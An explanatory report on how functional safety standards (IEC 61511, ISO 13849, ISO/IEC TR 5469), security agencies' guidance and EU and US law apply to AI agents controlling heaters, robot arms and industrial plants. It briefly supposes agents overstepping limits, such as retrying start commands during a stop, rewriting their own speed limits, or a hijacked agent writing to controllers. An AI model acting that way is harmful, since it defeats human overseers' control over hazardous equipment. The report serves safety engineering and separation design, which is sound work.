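Class B software has to detect faults in the electronics it runs on. A microcontroller might regularly test its memory, check its clock against a second one and confirm that its program has not changed, then open the relay if any test fails. A manufacturer can build these tests into a small chip, but not into a language model that runs on a provider's servers. The practical answer is to keep the agent out of the class B function and put the protective code in a part of the device that the agent cannot rewrite.

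Remote operation means controlling an appliance by a command sent from out of sight of it, which covers nearly everything an agent does. IEC 60335-1 generally requires somebody to set the operating time before a remote start, unless the appliance stops by itself at the end of a cycle or can safely run continuously. Controls on the appliance take priority over remote ones. If remote operation could be hazardous, a person must first enable it at the appliance.

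`set_pin` meets none of these conditions. It turns the heater on with no time limit, and the board has no local control to override it. The `heat_for` tool described earlier comes closer, since every call includes a duration and the firmware enforces it. A switch marked "remote" on the front of the box would meet the remaining conditions, as long as it cuts power to the relay instead of just sending a signal that the agent can ignore.

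### Robots and other machines

For machinery, many manufacturers use ISO 13849-1, which grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e. *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety* lists the three factors that determine the level a function needs: how badly somebody could be hurt, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the danger. An agent can change the last two. A person who has watched a machine repeat one cycle for months knows when to keep clear, but cannot anticipate a movement the agent has just generated. A robot arm may therefore need a higher level under an agent than under a fixed program.

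The standard also covers how a safety function behaves when one part fails. According to Texas Instruments (2022), the edition of ISO 10218-1 then in force required industrial robots to reach performance level d with a structure that tolerates any single fault, or the equivalent at SIL 2. After a fault, the robot had to stay in a safe state until someone corrected the fault.

Universal Robots states that each safety function on its arms fails dangerously less than 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or less than once in about 630 years. When a customer connects another device to a safety function, that device's failure rate is added to the robot's. If the customer routes the stop signal through an agent's server that fails to pass it on about once a year, the combined function fails about 600 times as often as the robot's own. An agent may have a stop tool in addition to the wired button, but the safety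 calculation should not count the tool.

IEC 60204-1, the source of the three stop categories described earlier, also requires that a stop command override a start command and that releasing the emergency stop not restart the machine by itself. These rules help protect against software that retries. If an agent sends "start" every ten seconds because the arm isn't moving, the arm could move as soon as somebody releases the button. The machine should discard any start command that arrives during a stop and require a new one from a person who can see the area.

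### Process plants

IEC 61511 is the functional safety standard for refineries, chemical plants and similar facilities. Its 2003 edition requires the ordinary control system to be separate from the safety system, unless the company designs both to the safety standard. IEC specifies that even programming access to ordinary software must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of a safety function. Letting an agent load programs into an ordinary controller would violate this requirement if safety functions ran on the same controller without adequate protection.

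Another rule is that a device should not perform both control and safety functions if its failure would create a need for the safety function and also disable that function, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. The relay on the drying box would break this rule if the firmware's overheating protection also relied on it, because welded contacts would both cause overheating and disable the protection.

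After a safety system shuts a process down, the process must stay shut down until somebody resets it, unless the specification allows otherwise. The system must normally also have a manual stop, such as a push button, that works independently of its computer. Under these rules, a thermal cut-off that closes again at 40 °C would need special justification, as would a reset tool on an agent's server.

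An ordinary control system may count as a layer of protection, but only a weak one. The 2003 edition limits its risk reduction to a factor of less than 10. IEC's preview of the current edition shows that the subject has moved to clause 9.3, where the limit is 10 according to the consultancy Kenexis. If an agent watches for overheating and switches the heater off when a thermostat fails, the plant could claim at most that the agent stops nine incidents in ten, however well it performs in trials. The plant should not claim any risk reduction from the agent if the agent caused the overheating.

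IEC 61511 also covers changes to a plant. Under HSE's *Discipline guidance*, inspectors assess modifications against clause 17 of the standard, and HSE expects companies to confirm that the safety functions still work afterwards. A company that uses an agent through a provider's website may not know when the model has changed. It would at least need a fixed model version, copies of the prompt and tool descriptions, and tests to repeat before each update.

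HSE's advice on remote diagnosis was written for human specialists but also suits agents. It distinguishes connections that can only monitor a plant from those that can operate it and those that can change its software. HSE says companies should justify why they need the connection and check whether a fault could let somebody do more than the permitted mode allows. An agent used to explain alarms needs only the monitoring connection. If it reaches the plant through a server that also offers `write_register`, only its instructions keep it to monitoring.

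### AI inside a safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, is the most direct guidance on AI. As a technical report, it offers information and examples but sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid it.

The report classifies AI by its role. At usage levels A and B, it is part of a safety-related system or helps engineers develop one. At level C, it performs no safety function but can affect one indirectly, for instance by changing how often a safety system has to act. At level D, separation and limits on its behaviour keep it from affecting safety functions.

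An agent that switches the drying box's relay directly fits the definition of level C almost word for word, because its mistakes create demands on the cut-off. An agent that can only set a target for a thermostat comes close to level D, provided it cannot change the firmware or wear out the relay.

The classification also divides technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods. When the report appeared, nobody knew of methods that would reduce the risk of class III technology sufficiently. The Bureau of Indian Standards text places deep learning models in class II or III. A general-purpose language model probably belongs in class III, because nobody can specify in advance everything it should do.

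For class III, the report's example table lists no recognised solution at levels A to C. At level D, the usual risk-reduction methods are enough whatever the technology. The most useful question for anyone connecting an agent to a heater is therefore how to separate the agent from the safety functions, since improving the model may make the system work better but doesn't change the class.

TR 5469 describes several architectures that could support such a separation, including one much like Simplex and another that restricts the AI to a safe range. It warns that simple limits on the output are often unsuitable for physical systems, because the state of the equipment continues to change after the command changes, as when the drying box's heating element stays hot after being switched off. If the limits are very tight, the AI ends up doing whatever the limiter would have done, and the owner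 gains nothing from having the AI.

ISO and IEC are developing the TS 22440 series to succeed their 2024 report, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*. BSI, the British standards body, describes its scope as covering all types of AI, with details specific to machine learning and some attention to security threats. DIN, the German standards body, lists part 1 in *Artificial intelligence* as a project that will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* is to contain examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. Neither part appears to have been published by early December, and BSI's catalogue still listed the 2024 report as current in August.

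New guidance on AI may not cover language models. In June, ISO (2026) published a specification on the risks of machine learning in medical devices, but it excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI.

### Human operators also make mistakes

People run dangerous equipment every day, and none of them could pass a test of 600,000 commands. HEART, a method for estimating human error that J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s, assigns a typical error rate of 0.0004 to a familiar, well-designed routine task. A person who adjusted the drying box twice an hour at that rate would make seven errors a year. Even if only one in ten were dangerous, the rate of dangerous errors would be eight times the upper limit of SIL 1, so it may seem unfair to hold an agent to that standard.

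If a human action is part of a safety system, IEC 61511 requires engineers to include the person's reliability when they calculate the system's. Britain's Health and Safety Executive typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action on one demand in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may claim a failure rate of one in a hundred at best.

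An agent might match these figures for responding to alarms. Handling 29 representative alarms without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, that it misses no more than one in ten, and handling 299 would show that it misses no more than one in a hundred. A plant could run such a test in simulation within days. Agents also don't fall asleep, and they can read every alarm when many arrive at once.

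However, HSE accepts a company's claim of better than one operator failure in ten only under two conditions. The alarm must be independent of the ordinary control system, unless that system also meets the safety standard, and the operator must have a written response that is "simple, obvious and invariant". An agent that runs the process and also answers its alarms would not be independent. If the right response is that simple, a relay or a few lines of firmware can carry it out without a language model.

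When a provider updates a model, all the agents that use it may make the same mistake on the same day, whereas human owners will misjudge their heaters in different ways and at different times. However, a provider that finds the mistake can correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with people.

Adding a person to an agent also doesn't necessarily combine the strengths of both. TR 5469 gives the example of an automated car that is driving slowly because the road is covered in invisible ice. The driver doesn't know about the ice, sees no reason to go so slowly, and takes over. The owner of the drying box could make a similar mistake by overriding an agent that has switched the heater off because the readings make no sense.

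Engineers have usually responded to human error by building equipment that tolerates it. HSE recommends that control systems prevent or verify any operator command that might place a demand on the protective system. A plant that already has these safeguards has part of what it needs for an agent, as long as the agent's commands go through them too.

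## Official guidance and law

Functional safety standards are usually voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires them. Security agencies have also published voluntary advice on AI in industrial systems. The binding rules come mainly from laws on machines, products and workplaces, and a person's duties under them depend on whether they sell, modify or only use the equipment.

### The agencies' advice on operational technology

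In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, joint advice for owners of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre led the work. The advice sets out four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. Under the second principle, owners should first check whether an established technology would do the job. For example, a thermostat can hold a drying box at 30 °C.

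The agencies also list examples of AI use at each level of an industrial network.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies |
| 2 | Control-room systems for one process | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site | Forecasting maintenance, advising operators |
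| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows |

The list gives examples of established and possible uses, and the agencies do not prohibit others. But none of the examples resembles an agent on the business network, at level 4, using a `write_register` tool to write directly to a controller on level 1.

The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because it may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means functional safety. By this reading, an agent should not decide whether a tripped cut-off can be reset, but it could still choose the target temperature for a thermostat that has separate protection.

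The agencies advise owners to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. If AI changes the control logic, they suggest bringing in a person when a safety threshold is reached, another sensor gives cause for concern or the equipment changes state. This is more practical than having a person approve every command. To ensure that people can still judge the situation, the agencies want operators to keep their manual skills and check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

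If the AI fails, the process should return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger this switch, and add the new kinds of failure AI introduces to their safety procedures. Logs should record the AI under its own identity, because if it uses an engineer's account, nobody can tell from the log which of them took an action such as closing a relay.

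The advice is least specific about AI that controls equipment directly, where the risk is greatest. It gives no figure for how reliable an AI controller should be, and its detailed example is a hypothetical system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead but doesn't control anything.

### What the agencies added in 2026

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six of the agencies published in May, deals specifically with agents and is stricter than the earlier document. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise that a person should approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

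The six agencies wrote mainly about office and server systems, and some of their advice needs adapting for hardware. For example, they recommend that an agent in an uncertain situation stop and refer the matter to a person, but the drying box's agent needs to open the relay before it stops.

They also recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents. For each command, an analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The method suits agents well because it also identifies harm from commands that are never sent. A list of forbidden commands for the drying box would not include "heater off", but the box can overheat if the agent fails to send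 that command.

In April, CISA (2026) and four other US government bodies published a guide to zero trust in operational technology. Zero trust means checking every request, even those from inside the network. This checking helps against stolen access, but a hijacked agent still passes an identity check.

### Where an agent sits under IEC 62443

IEC 62443, the industrial security series, offers a more precise way to plan an agent's access. The owner groups equipment with the same security needs into zones, which are linked by controlled connections called conduits. The owner then assesses the risk to each zone and assigns it a target security level from 1 to 4. Business systems and control systems belong in different zones, and safety equipment should be separate from both.

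A security level, unlike a SIL, describes the attacker that a zone should withstand, from someone who causes harm by accident or casual misuse at level 1 to a well-funded specialist at level 4. Knowledge of industrial systems is one difference between a level 2 and a level 3 attacker. AI agents have now navigated unfamiliar industrial networks in tests, which makes that knowledge easier to obtain, so some zones that owners planned for level 2 may need level 3.

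An agent with write access fits best in its own zone, along with its harness and MCP server. The conduit to the control zone could then let the agent read any value but write only the drying box's target temperature. A firewall that parses Modbus can distinguish reads from writes, but the PLC should still check the requested temperature. The agent should have no conduit to the safety zone. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent's zone also needs a conduit to the internet, which the owner should account for when planning the zone's security.

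The agencies' guidance on networks is hard to reconcile with giving an agent direct control. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no persistent access to the plant's network. An agent that only gives advice can work this way, but one with write access cannot, because its commands have to enter that network.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It defines machinery, roughly, as linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. A heated box without a fan would not normally qualify, and household appliances generally fall under other laws. The Regulation also excludes machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. That exclusion could cover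 a rig built for one experiment, but probably not a liquid handler sold through a catalogue.

Several of its design requirements apply directly to machines that agents might control:

- Connecting another device, including a remote one, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Neither must losing the power supply or the network connection.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
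- Nobody, including the machine itself, may change settings or rules where this could create a hazard.
- Emergency stops may back up other safeguards but not replace them.

A robot arm that keeps operating dangerously when its agent goes offline would fail the second requirement, whatever caused the outage. The third requirement poses a problem for anyone selling a general-purpose agent as part of a machine, because the manufacturer has to define the task in advance.

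Under the Regulation, a safety component is a physical or digital part that performs a safety function and that a company places on the market separately. A part qualifies only if its failure would endanger people and the machine could function without it or with an ordinary part in its place. The Regulation's list of examples includes "software ensuring safety functions".

Manufacturers can assess most safety components themselves. However, a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a member state for this work, must assess safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The same applies to such systems when they are built into a machine. A logic unit that ensures safety functions, such as a safety PLC, needs this outside assessment only if the manufacturer has not fully followed the relevant European standards.

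### Is a limits file a safety component?

A limits file under the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) might cap a robot arm's speed. According to *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, such limits perform a safety function, so whoever writes the file may have written a regulated safety component. Whether this is true depends on several conditions. According to the article, self-declaration will no longer be enough for high-risk categories.

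| Condition in the Regulation | Does a limits file for a robot arm meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is a physical or digital component | Probably, if a driver enforces the file. Doubtful if the file only informs the model |
| It is meant to perform a safety function | Yes, if the limits protect people. No, if they protect only the arm or a sample |
| A company places it on the market separately | Yes, for a driver that a company supplies on its own, even free of charge. No, for a file built into the arm or written by a laboratory for itself |
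| Its failure endangers people | Less likely if the arm's own safety controller enforces the same limit |
| The machine can function without it | Yes, because the arm works without MHS |

The suggestion is therefore right in some cases, such as when a software company sells a driver meant to keep a robot arm slow enough to be safe around people, but wrong for most files that owners would write. The MHS specification is probably not a safety component either, because it contains no limits for any particular machine.

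The claim about self-declaration is weaker. A fixed limit of 250 millimetres a second does not learn or change, so it is not self-evolving, and the software company could normally assess its own driver. This is true even though the driver's limits restrict an AI, and even if an agent helped to write the file, as long as the limits stay fixed afterwards.

Other designs are harder to classify. Suppose a camera system slows the arm when somebody approaches, using a trained model that does not learn after sale. This is machine learning used for a safety function, but the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so lawyers could disagree about whether the system needs a notified body. An agent that rewrites the arm's speed limits as it gains experience fits that term much more closely, and would probably also break the rule against hazardous changes to settings.

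Under the design requirements, a manufacturer that sells an arm with an MHS interface has to make sure that connecting an agent does not create a hazard, whether or not anyone classifies the limits in the file as a safety component.

### The July 2026 amendments and the AI Act

In July 2026, the EU amended the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, as machinery with AI had faced rules under both. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. They will cover matters such as risk management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

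DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), an industry association statement, puts the saving at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning, because AI increasingly does what mechanical safeguards or human judgement used to do. The amendments kept the outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions, which becomes mandatory in January 2027. The risk is that manufacturers could sell such systems for a year and a half or longer before the additional AI requirements apply. In June, lawmakers were also discussing a proposal for further changes on digital documents and technical specifications, which is covered in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026).

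For products other than machinery, much depends on whether an AI system counts as high-risk, and the amendment narrowed that category. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance do not qualify.

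An agent sold to monitor a waterworks' pumps for dangerous pressure would probably be high-risk, but one sold to adjust the same pumps efficiently probably would not, even if one bad command could cause a flood. TR 5469, by contrast, also covers AI that only creates demands on a safety function.

The EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign trained people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no such duties.

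### Connected products and liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, so it would apply to a drying box sold with Wi-Fi. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, products must also be secure by default, and manufacturers must normally provide security updates for at least five years. Smart door locks and general-purpose home assistants face stricter assessment than most products. Free software published outside a commercial activity is exempt.

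The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. If a company sells a drying box with a built-in agent and the box sets fire to a flat, the resident has to prove that the box was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect or the causal link. The company can also be liable for a later software update.

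The directive covers injuries to people and damage to private property, but not damage to property used only for professional purposes, so a laboratory could not claim for ruined samples. It gives little guidance on a device that the owner assembled from a relay board, a heater and a language model subscription. The owner would have to show that one of these products was defective, and a model that sends a bad command through somebody else's `set_pin` tool is a difficult case. The directive has not yet taken effect, so no court has ruled on such a case under it.

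### The United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. Federal law mostly regulates the employer who uses a machine rather than the company that designs it. OSHA requires employers to guard dangerous moving parts and to follow the lockout rule described earlier. The "general duty" clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act also requires them to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA has no specific standard for robots or AI agents, so it would have to apply these general rules.

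Electrical equipment at work normally needs approval from a recognised testing laboratory. Custom-made equipment does not need this approval if the maker has determined from test data that it is safe and the employer keeps that data. A research group that builds a heater switched by a relay board for its staff would need to run those tests, which few hobby projects have done.

Most consumer products do not need federal approval before sale. The main safety standard for portable electric heaters is voluntary, although many shops require it. But if a company learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, it must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. Injured people can also sue under state law.

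### Who is covered

The rules give people who build or modify machines different duties from those who only use them. In the EU, an integrator who turns a bare robot arm into a working cell is usually the manufacturer of the finished machine. An employer who adds an agent to an existing machine also becomes its manufacturer, but only if the change is a "substantial modification", meaning one that the original manufacturer did not plan for, that creates or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures, such as guards that involve altering the safety control system. Connecting the agent would not meet this definition if the existing fence and light curtain are still sufficient.

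A non-professional who substantially modifies a machine for personal use is exempt from the manufacturer's duties. However, the definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who builds a machine and puts it into service for their own use, with no matching exemption for hobbyists. Read literally, the rules exempt a hobbyist who adds an agent to a bought robot arm but require one who builds the arm from parts to assess it and apply the CE mark. Authorities are unlikely to inspect home workshops for compliance.

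| Who | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must assess the product, apply the CE mark and answer for defects | State liability law, and a duty to report dangerous consumer products |
| Integrator | Usually the manufacturer of the finished machine | State liability law and contracts |
| Employer | Must provide safe work equipment, and may become the manufacturer after a substantial modification | OSHA's rules |
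| Hobbyist who modifies a machine | Exempt from the manufacturer's duties | No federal product duties for personal use |
| Hobbyist who builds a machine | A manufacturer on a literal reading, unless the machine is outside the Regulation's scope | No federal product duties for personal use |

A hobbyist whose heater burns down a neighbour's home may still be liable for negligence under either legal system. Neither requires anyone to inspect the heater beforehand, so hobbyists, who have the fewest safeguards, also receive the least outside checking.

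### Anthropic's commitments

Until the new EU rules take effect, much depends on what developers choose to do. When Anthropic opened the MHS preview in August 2026, it said it would build further safety evaluations with its partners and strengthen protections for the use of AI in the physical world. It was also developing a "physical safety roadmap" and promised to publish findings from the preview in its guidance on safe deployment when it makes the standard open source.

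Anthropic set no deadlines for these commitments, so none of them can be called late. By early December, it did not appear to have released the roadmap or the new evaluations, though it may be working on them privately. The findings are not due until the standard is open source, which has not happened yet.

Anthropic says the roadmap is meant to improve its policies and enforcement against misuse. That could help against attackers who use Claude to target industrial equipment, but the foaming well at Genentech involved no misuse, and neither would a heater left on overnight. Preventing such accidents depends more on the evaluations and deployment guidance. To be useful to an owner, these would need to cover what the drivers do when a sensor fails, a connection drops or a relay sticks.
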